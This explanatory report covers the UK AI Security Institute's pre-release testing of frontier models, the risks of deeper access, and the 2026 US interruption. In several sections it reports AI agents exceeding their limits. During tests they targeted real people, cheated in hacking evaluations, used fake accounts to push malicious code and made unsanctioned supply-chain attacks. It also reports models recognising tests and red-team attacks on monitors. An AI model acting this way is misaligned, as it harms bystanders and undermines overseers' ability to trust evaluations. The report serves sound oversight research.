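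Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, which is separate from the 2023 one and directs the government's whole AI strategy, including growth and public services. Lord Vallance chairs it, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that Ilott, who directed the original taskforce, runs the new one.

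The Institute for Government criticised the break-up of DSIT, which it called "a department that made sense" because it brought related policies together. For AISI, the move is attractive because it restores something like the closeness to the prime minister that helped the taskforce in 2023. But the institute has changed departments just as its leadership was changing.

Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI officer at GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. By November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that month. Leung gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and prime minister's adviser at the end of September for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung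 appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Hogarth, who was still chair in May, has been the main source of continuity.

AISI's funding is steadier. DSIT's research budget for the four years from April 2026 included £240 million for the institute, an average of £60 million a year. That is slightly below the £66 million a year it reports, so unless ministers add more, AISI will have to keep up with much more capable models on a flat budget. The New York Times gave a total of £360 million, which presumably includes earlier years. For comparison, the government has promised up to £500 million to its Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies.

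AISI's publications show roughly how it divides its research. Some teams study models' dangerous abilities, mainly in hacking, chemistry and biology. A red team attacks safeguards and looks for models that cheat or act against their users' wishes. Others work on control, meaning ways to contain an AI agent that nobody can fully trust, and on how models influence people, including through persuasion and flattery. Engineers build Inspect and the secure environments where the tests run. By March 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models.

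### Should AISI rely less on testing before release?

Nearly all of this was built around early access to models, which AISI cannot demand. After the White House interrupted that access for 17 days in September 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri argued that the institute "can no longer take privileged access for granted" and should develop work that depends less on it.

They first suggest that AISI should help build a British AI assurance industry, made up of companies that test and certify AI systems for customers. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. AISI would maintain Inspect as a shared tool, making it cheaper to start new firms. It would also help write the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them.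 Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit.

They also want AISI to become an international centre for neglected research problems, such as verification (the technical means of checking claims about AI systems) and how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think a British institute could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers, and they suggest that AISI work with the research agency ARIA.

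The case for spreading the risk is strong. Institutes in other countries already use Inspect, and no foreign government can switch it off. AISI can also test models with published weights without waiting for developers to give it access, as it did in July 2026 with China's Kimi K3.

It is less clear that the AI Security Institute (AISI) could do much less early testing and keep the strengths that Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to build on. AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits, and it has little else to offer that competes with industry salaries. Its tools are valuable partly because its staff use them on the newest systems. An assurance industry would not fill the gap, since private testers also need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. They could tell a power company whether a product is safe to install, but ministers would still want to know what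 the next model can do before it goes on sale.

There may also be a conflict of interest. The taskforce justified its existence in 2023 by saying that a "neutral third party" should develop the tests, but an institute with a mission to help British testing firms grow might find it awkward to report that their tests were poor.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the technical staff, whose capacity may be the hardest limit on their plan. With a flat budget and about 100 specialists, AISI could probably take on either verification research or the standards for critical infrastructure, but it would struggle to do both without taking people off the tests that built its reputation.

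## What does early access to a model consist of?

When a developer gives AISI early access to a model, it decides how much of the model the testers can use, what other information they get and how long they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate dimensions. A developer can be generous on one and strict on another, and deep access is of little use to testers who have only a few days.

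### One test from start to finish

A test starts with a voluntary agreement between the developer and the institute. In May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, they cover research and evaluations before and after release, and they allow testing in classified settings. The announcement only summarises the agreements, so outsiders can't tell from it how much notice a company must give or whether it may refuse a particular test. A developer may also want its own government's approval. The US government briefly withheld approval for AISI's tests in autumn 2026 and then reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

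The developer decides when to tell an institute about a coming model, since nobody else knows its schedule. The institute then decides whether the model is worth testing. AISI wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that it focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It judged this partly by the computing power used to train them, and acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems.

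AISI chooses the tests and does much of the work before it gets access to the model. Staff start from a risk model, an account of how someone might use AI to cause a particular harm, and design tests for the steps where a model could help. If the attacker in the risk model is a beginner, for example, the prompts should read like a beginner's, and testers can take them from recorded conversations. Staff write up the methods, the scores they will compare the model with and a draft of the report, and research directors and outside advisers review these before anyone connects to the model. AISI adopted this practice, which scientists call preregistration, largely to save time later, but it also makes it harder for testers to change their standard of success after seeing the results.

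Setting up access is mostly security work. AISI gives each company and each test its own code name and keeps a list of the staff who may know the details. The developer can leave the model on its own servers and let testers send it prompts through an API, a connection between computer programs. If the model will act as an agent, AISI also builds a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run commands without reaching the institute's other systems.

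AISI also used to give agents open internet access in cyber tests, because a human attacker would have it. The agents that targeted real people in July 2026 used that access. AISI's *Incident Report* concedes that the institute had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. Staff must now justify internet access, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

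In 2024, AISI was piloting a tiered approach to testing. Automated tests, such as large sets of questions whose answers another model grades, take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a worrying advance, specialists spend another week or two probing the model by hand. A large advance calls for several weeks of work by experts in the relevant field. This can include an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

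The developer decides how long the testing window lasts, and it is often too short for full testing. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations. According to AISI's 2024 timings, a week is enough to run the automated tests but barely enough to check the results.

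AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before a model is released, and it has to judge how much to reveal. The company needs enough detail to fix weaknesses, but if it knew every test question, it could train the model to pass, even by accident. Some findings may also involve national security, and in 2024 AISI was still working out how to share those.

The developer decides what to fix. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary, reports that OpenAI took no more than one business day to repair two flaws that CAISI had found in one of its agents. Work on safeguards can become a cycle in which the developer strengthens a filter and the testers attack it again. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes both institutes testing several versions of the same defence.

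The developer also decides on the release, and the institute may publish results afterwards. The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes selected results but keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, techUK reported in 2024. AISI says it can't publish everything because the results often contain sensitive material.

### From the finished product to the weights

The most limited kind of access is to the product as users get it. Testers learn how the model and its filters respond to an ordinary customer, and the developer gives away little beyond an early look. However, testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. Commercial limits on use can also stop them from running enough attempts for a reliable result. Even this access carries some risk for the developer, since a rival could collect large numbers of answers and train a copy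 on them, a technique called distillation.

A version with reduced safeguards removes much of the ambiguity. Developers can supply a "helpful-only" model, which they have not trained to refuse, and switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Testers then see roughly what a criminal could get from the model after breaking every safeguard. They can also compare this version with the finished product to estimate how much protection the safeguards add. This access is risky because anyone who misused it or stole the testers' passwords could get the model's help with harmful requests. Developers nevertheless provide CAISI with such versions "frequently", according to NIST, and AISI has called them essential.

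Testers learn even more if they can read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. It can show whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because it held back. Developers can also share internal safety signals, such as the outputs of classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag dangerous requests. A red team can use these signals to see which of its attempts nearly succeeded and find weaknesses faster, but a leak would help criminals in the same way. Whittaker reports that in 2025 AISI had access to helpful-only models from OpenAI and to the reasoning of a safety monitor.

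Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples that the testers choose. It can bring out abilities that earlier safety training had suppressed, and it shows what customers could do if the developer sold them fine-tuning access. But it can also produce a more dangerous model than the one the developer supplied, and the training examples would help someone else do the same. Some testers with this middle level of access can also see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, which lets them estimate how often it would give a certain answer without running the same prompt thousands of times. However, researchers have shown that outsiders can use these probabilities to work out parts of a model's design.

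With the weights, or equivalent access to everything inside the model, testers can study the model's internal activity. They can look for patterns associated with lying, or alter the activity to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Charnock and colleagues argue that such methods can uncover dangerous abilities that testing with prompts misses entirely. But this access exposes the developer's whole product. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network.

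Testers can study a model's weights without holding a copy, either by working at the developer's offices or by sending their analyses to its servers and receiving only the results. Either arrangement would avoid the worst risk, but would take up the time of the developer's engineers, who are usually busy just before a launch. Whittaker's summary of what Anthropic and OpenAI provided in 2025 covers documentation, internal tools and live classifier signals, but not weights.

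Information about the model is separate from these levels of access. A developer might share its own test results in full, or might offer only an assurance. For instance, OpenAI told the testing organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is useful to know, but it doesn't let METR check the quality of the internal tests.

### What could go wrong with deeper access?

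The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on how outsiders' access to closed models could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) present the results as an Access–Risk Matrix in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They rate a risk as high if the access is a main route to the harm and the harm would be much harder to cause without it. The table gives their ratings for three kinds of access, and a dash marks a risk they consider not applicable.

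| Risk | Asking questions | Reading the model's internals | Changing the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstruction of the developer's methods | Low | Medium | – |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
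| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the test | Medium | – | High |

The last column, which includes fine-tuning, is the worst overall, but no kind of access is safe in every row. Someone who can only ask the model questions may still find a way past its safeguards, which is what a red team is supposed to do.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. They studied private evaluators rather than government bodies. A national institute with vetted staff might deserve a lower rating for accidents, though it may also attract more capable spies. Google supported the project, but its interests don't seem to have pushed the conclusions towards secrecy, since the paper argues for controlled access instead of blanket restrictions.

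Most of the proposed controls are familiar from ordinary computer security, such as passwords that expire automatically and access limited to a single task. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions to prevent theft, but this control is awkward for government testers. AISI has sought guarantees that companies will not log its tests, to protect the tests' integrity. AISI could perhaps keep the logs itself and open them only after a suspected breach, but the developer would then have to trust AISI to notice one.

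Researchers also define the terms for access differently. Both papers use a three-level scale, from black-box access (asking questions and seeing answers) through grey-box access (seeing or changing some internals) to white-box access (seeing everything). Charnock and colleagues count seeing a model's raw reasoning as black-box access, while Hurel and colleagues count it as grey-box. Two companies could therefore both promise "black-box access" and provide noticeably different levels of access.

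### How much does a failed test prove?

If a model tries to break into a simulated network ten times and fails every time, that is weak evidence that it can't break in.

If the model's true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that it fails all of n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Testers can work out how large p would have to be before such a run of failures became implausible. By the usual 95% standard, they draw the line where the run would happen only 5% of the time. So they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

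p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After ten failures, the model might still succeed about one time in four. Even a 3% success rate, which remains plausible after 100 failures, may be too high, because an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

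The formula assumes that the chance of success is the same on every attempt, that the attempts are independent and that the testers score them correctly. These assumptions can fail, as independence did during the July 2026 incident. AISI found that one agent had left accounts and instructions on a public website, and that later agents in the same evaluation had discovered and used them.

A more common problem is that testers stop every attempt too early. In that case, 100 failures show only that the model rarely succeeds within the limit. AISI's July 2026 briefing *More compute, more capability* examines this problem. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that an agent may use on a task. The cap controls costs, and it did little harm when models got stuck early and gained nothing from more time, but newer models often keep making progress.

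About 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite of narrow cyber challenges were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, no model succeeded with less than 30 million. A tester who capped each attempt at 10 million could have seen 100 failures in 100 attempts, put the success rate below 3%, and badly underestimated what the model could do.

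A low token cap cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first, and those are probably the ones that matter most for catastrophic risk. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

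The token budget greatly affects the headline figures. AISI measures a model's time horizon, which here means the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Because newer models make better use of extra tokens, the trend in time horizons among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that relied on tests with the smaller budget would have underestimated the models' capabilities and thought it had more time to prepare than it did.

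More computing power doesn't help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. The gains seem strongest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code to see if it fails. AISI also cautions that human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and says it has tested the link between working time and tokens only for cyber and software tasks.

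Testing on short tasks is fairly affordable. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security company Irregular, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, 100 attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $78,000, which AISI can afford. But each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so further gains get steadily more expensive. Time may be a tighter limit than money. An institute can run many attempts at once, but a single long attempt has to proceed step by step, and the testing window may close before it ends.

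AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports how the results change with budget. It is also trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, and to find the smallest budget that gives an informative answer. A separate tool, optstop, ends a series of attempts once the estimate is precise enough, which saves computing power for tasks where the answer is still uncertain.

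### What testing before release can miss

Larger budgets can't make a test prove that a model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but never that it has no more. The upper limit given by the formula above applies only to the success rate with one set of prompts, tools and budget, and somebody may later find a better set. Similarly, AISI said in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out nearly everything that a determined attacker could get from a model.

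Testers also want plenty of time and the final version of the model, but they can rarely have both. A developer that shares an early version weeks before release may change it a good deal in the meantime. Tests of the early version probably overstate the danger if the developer then adds a stronger filter, and they may miss abilities that the model gains from further training. In 2024 AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and resemble the final one, but it did not yet know how to define how similar they had to be.

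Models keep changing after release. A developer may add web search or let customers fine-tune the model, and outsiders may write software that makes it a better agent. AISI has argued that such changes should prompt new tests. Without new tests, the only results may be for a version that people no longer use.

Tests timed to a release are even less useful for a model that the company keeps for itself. Engineers there may give such a model broad access to company systems months before any customer sees it. The voluntary agreements can cover these models, and by May 2026 CAISI had evaluated some that were still unreleased, but the developer chooses whether to offer them. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its researchers also attack the monitoring systems that companies use to watch models internally. This work helps even if the researchers never see the next internal model.

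Confidentiality makes all this hard for outsiders to judge. NIST (2025) cites blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that CAISI's tests led to concrete improvements. Companies have much more reason to publicise flaws they fixed than flaws they left alone, so the public record probably makes the process look more effective than it is.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had put an AI agent in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Apollo Research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in its tests, but worried that this might have been because the model recognised them as tests.

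Access to a model's reasoning helps because a model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that it doesn't. A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested can also skew the results in either direction. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test will look safer than it is, while one that attacks people it wrongly believes are fictional may look more dangerous than it is. AISI could not say for certain which of the agents' actions in July 2026 came from that mistake.

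## How dependable has Britain's voluntary access been?

On 12 June 2023 Rishi Sunak said at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give Britain "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The published text, *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), doesn't specify how long before release the access would begin, which models it would cover, how much of a model officials could examine, or what would happen if a company backed out. Because the commitment was to "early or priority" access, a developer could also keep its word by giving priority access to a model already on sale, for example by lifting the usual limits on use.

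A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. Sunak said the aim was to build better evaluations and understand the opportunities and risks of AI. He did not promise that officials would check each new model before its public release.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

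At the Bletchley summit in November, ten countries, the European Union and a group of companies that now included Meta, Microsoft and xAI endorsed a statement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is clearer about timing than Sunak's June speech, since the participants accepted that models should be tested for dangerous abilities both before and after deployment.

The statement is less helpful to Britain on who does the testing. In it, governments recognised their growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", and said they would work with other governments "as appropriate". Most frontier models come from American companies, so this wording gave the leading role to the US government. Other countries where a model was going to be deployed could expect to hear the results if sharing them was safe. No company promised in the statement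 to show Britain an unreleased model.

Sunak described the outcome more boldly in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), given the same day. He announced a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release, and thanked the companies for agreeing to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. The companies may well have agreed to this in private. But when American officials insisted in 2026 on seeing American models first, the Bletchley statement supported their position more than Britain's.

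### The record up to summer 2026

In February 2024 AISI reported that it had begun testing models before release. In April Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given it pre-release access. Both accounts can be true, because AISI did not name the models and they could all have come from one company. If Politico was right, most of the companies had not yet provided the access Sunak had announced ten months earlier.

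The record improved later that year. The table lists the main public evidence and where it comes from.

| Published | Claim | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | AISI has begun testing unnamed models before release | AISI |
| April 2024 | Most leading developers have not given access before release | Politico |
| November 2024 | AISI and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release | AISI |
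| December 2024 | The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before release | AISI |
| November 2025 | AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI |
| April 2026 | AISI tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | AISI |
| September 2026 | AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release | Cabinet Office |
| September 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first | Financial Times |

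Anthropic and OpenAI have both written publicly about AISI's work on their safeguards, so AISI is not the only source for the claims about these two companies. Google DeepMind, the third company in Sunak's promise, is harder to assess. It signed a new research memorandum with AISI in December 2025, but AISI's list of publications includes no report devoted to a Google DeepMind model. AISI publishes only some of its results, so it may still have tested several of the company's models.

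AISI has also found partners beyond the original three. In February 2026 it agreed to study the risks of artificial voices with the voice company ElevenLabs. In May it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on evaluating dangerous abilities, testing safeguards and helping society withstand AI's effects. The same list shows no partnership with Meta or xAI, although both took part in the Bletchley summit.

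No one has published the share of major models that AISI saw before their release, which would settle how well the companies complied. The institute had tested more than 30 models by March 2026, but that total includes tests after release. It is also unclear how much of the improvement was due to Britain. AISI carried out the first two tests it reported in detail jointly with the American institute, and the companies may have cared more about pleasing their own government.

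### Washington steps in

Britain had a warning in June 2026, when the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Keir Starmer's government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a limited set of approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given AISI the model before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not explain why. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the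 company was working with the US government to widen access.

The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls this the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. That can't be right if Politico's 2024 report was accurate. Jones makes the narrower claim that it was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

The loss of access mattered more than usual because Mythos 5.1 was not on sale, so AISI could not test it as a customer, as it can with public models. The Cabinet Office nevertheless avoided criticising Anthropic. It said that AISI was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before. As long as OpenAI was still cooperating, the omission could be taken for one company's decision about one model.

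On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. President Trump had met the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations two days earlier. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

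The senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. If a new model can find flaws in software that American agencies use, the agencies have reason to want them fixed before more people get access to the model. AISI had also disclosed in August that it had failed to contain agents in its own tests, which might have made American officials nervous.

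But the official's justification was mostly about nationality. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official telling Politico, "Because they're American companies", and adding that Washington had done the same with every new frontier model. If this was already the policy, it had not stopped AISI from testing GPT-6 Astra before release three weeks earlier. Perhaps American agencies had finished with Astra by then, in which case the policy made Britain wait but did not deny it access. Even so, if an American review lasted until launch day, AISI could be left with no time to test the model before release.

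The reports disagree on which models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Politico cited Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic was complying. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House prompted the restriction on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and it released the model more than three weeks before the request became public. Still, Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the US government makes the explanation plausible.

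Neither company defended or disputed the request in public. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position and would again let developers share unreleased models with AISI. The newspaper credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. According to Butcher, the restored access also covered Google DeepMind. Reuters reported in The Straits Times that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions, so the public account of the reversal depends heavily on one newspaper.

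Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But if Anthropic was already following Washington's wishes when it released Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted at least 40 days for that company. The reversal only gave developers the same permission to share their models that they had before.

Commentators had already drawn different lessons from the Mythos 5.1 decision, The Next Web reported. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, foreign institutes that rely on early access to American models can look as if they are trying to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI,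 thought the decision was a loss for safety in general, because he thinks AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. The lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get earlier access if it stopped regulating online speech the way it does.

McBride's prediction looks too bleak after the October reversal, but his account of American motives fits the official's remark about American companies. Byrne's suggestion points to a further weakness, because a government that grants access as a favour can ask for something unrelated in return.

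### What developers gain and risk

The companies have mostly kept cooperating, partly for the free expert criticism and partly for the credibility that government testing gives them. OpenAI itself classed GPT-6 Astra as having a "critical" level of hacking ability, and a company releasing such a model would much rather launch it after a government test than without one.

Cooperation also reduces the pressure for a law, because ministers who already get the models they want have less reason to spend parliamentary time on requiring access. Withholding a model increases that pressure. After the report about Mythos 5.1, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for governments to make independent testing mandatory.

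But developers that give access risk leaks, delays and embarrassing results. In 2026 they also risked offending their own government. Anthropic had temporarily lost its foreign users in June, so it probably had more to fear from the American government than from the British one. Refusing Britain access had few immediate consequences, since it broke no law and ministers did not publicly criticise developers for it.

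### Can AISI criticise the companies it depends on?

A company could influence AISI without threatening it, because staff know that their research, and much of the institute's appeal to recruits, depends on getting the next model. They might soften a sentence, hold back a result or choose a less awkward subject, and no outsider would find out. The Cabinet Office responded mildly to the loss of Mythos 5.1, as we would expect from a government that wanted the next model, although ministers may simply have judged that they would get further in private.

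AISI's publications are the best evidence against this worry. In February 2026 it described an automated attack that could break through the best-defended systems. In July it reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. In August it disclosed that AI agents had targeted real people during its tests. The most serious case involved Mythos 5, which took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 attempts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

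However, the August report is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. AISI was partly at fault for the incident because it had given the agents internet access, and it could hardly have kept quiet about tests that affected outsiders.

AISI had more choice about what it published on 28 September. It reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had let the institute test Astra before its launch. AISI published the finding even though Politico had reported the White House's request four days before, which gave the institute strong reason to want OpenAI's support.

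There is also little sign that companies punish criticism. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks after the August report, but press reports suggest that Washington was the cause. On 23 October, after the White House had relented, Anthropic and AISI each published an investigation of the incident. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible reasons were better training and the models' awareness that they were being tested, and a developer would obviously prefer people to believe the first. If AISI had been afraid of Anthropic, it would probably have left that disagreement out.

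All of these publications concern how models behave. AISI would find it harder to publicly criticise a company's decision, such as releasing a model without fixing a serious flaw the company knew about. No title on AISI's list suggests a report of that kind. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is because no developer has done such a thing or because AISI raised the matter privately to protect its access.

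## How was the American testing centre built, and who controls it now?

At the end of October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Later that week, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was at the Bletchley summit, her department announced a US AI Safety Institute to carry out part of the order. The department put the institute inside NIST, an existing standards body, whereas Britain had built its own around a team of recruits with direct access to the prime minister. The American institute has since had two more names, a different mission and at least four heads.

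### How the mission changed

The institute's original mission was broad. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", from evaluating the most advanced models to setting standards for authenticating AI-generated content.

Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House, where she had helped shape Biden's order. Its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, came from NIST, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. The strategy they published in May 2024 started from the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety", according to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. Within a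 year of Biden's order, the U.S. Department of Commerce had assembled an AI safety consortium of about 280 members.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Its new job was to be "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI. Purdue University's *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page about a partner organisation, still uses this wording. The table compares the founding announcement with the duties now listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most of the differences date from the 2025 change.

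| Subject | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to study | "Emerging AI risks" and "known impacts" | "Demonstrable risks", such as those to cybersecurity and biosecurity, and chemical weapons |
| Standards | Safety, security, testing and the authentication of AI-generated content | Voluntary standards for industry, and American "dominance" of international ones |
| Main partners | Universities, industry, civil society and allied institutes | Industry and other federal agencies |
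| Adversaries' models | Not mentioned | Tests for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Foreign regulation | Not mentioned | Guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" |

The word "demonstrable" could exclude risks that nobody has yet seen in practice. In 2025 it might have ruled out most work on loss of control, which is not among the examples. That work would be harder to rule out now, because AI agents have attacked real people during a British government test.

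The task in the last row gives the centre a conflict of interest, whoever supervises it. If the centre publicly reports a serious flaw in an American model, it gives foreign governments an argument for the rules it is supposed to resist.

A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: AI adoption at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Evaluation was not a separate focus area, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the centre had kept testing models, even though people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration.

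The 2026 renaming changed much less. On 29 September President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which led federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "SI". *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA explanatory page (Friesen, 2024, since updated), cites the order. By 12 October news reports were calling the centre CAISSI. The opening sentence of its mission is the same as CAISI's, apart from the new name and abbreviation. The centre still covers commercial AI in general, although researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability.

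### What the agreements cover

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the institute's first agreements with developers in August 2024. Both agreements remained in place after the change of president, but NIST said in May 2026 that the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same month, so it then had agreements with five developers, but not with Meta.

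Besides research and testing, the agreements support information sharing, partly to help the government understand how the United States compares with its competitors. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts the centre convenes from several agencies. This should help with weapons risks in particular, since a standards body can't be expected to have weapons expertise of its own.

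It is less clear who leads the classified testing that the agreements allow, because the centre's mission gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations. Presumably a security agency leads the classified ones and the centre arranges access to the model.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. This total can't be compared directly with AISI's count of models, because one model can go through several evaluations. It also includes work done after models were released, and NIST's announcement did not break it down by company or type of risk. The total is large for such a small organisation, so either many of the evaluations were fairly quick or other agencies did part of the work.

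Federal purchasing gives CAISI one source of influence that doesn't depend on these agreements. According to NIST, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. Companies that ignore voluntary testing may take CAISI more seriously if they want to sell to the government.

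### Ten million dollars and no permanent director

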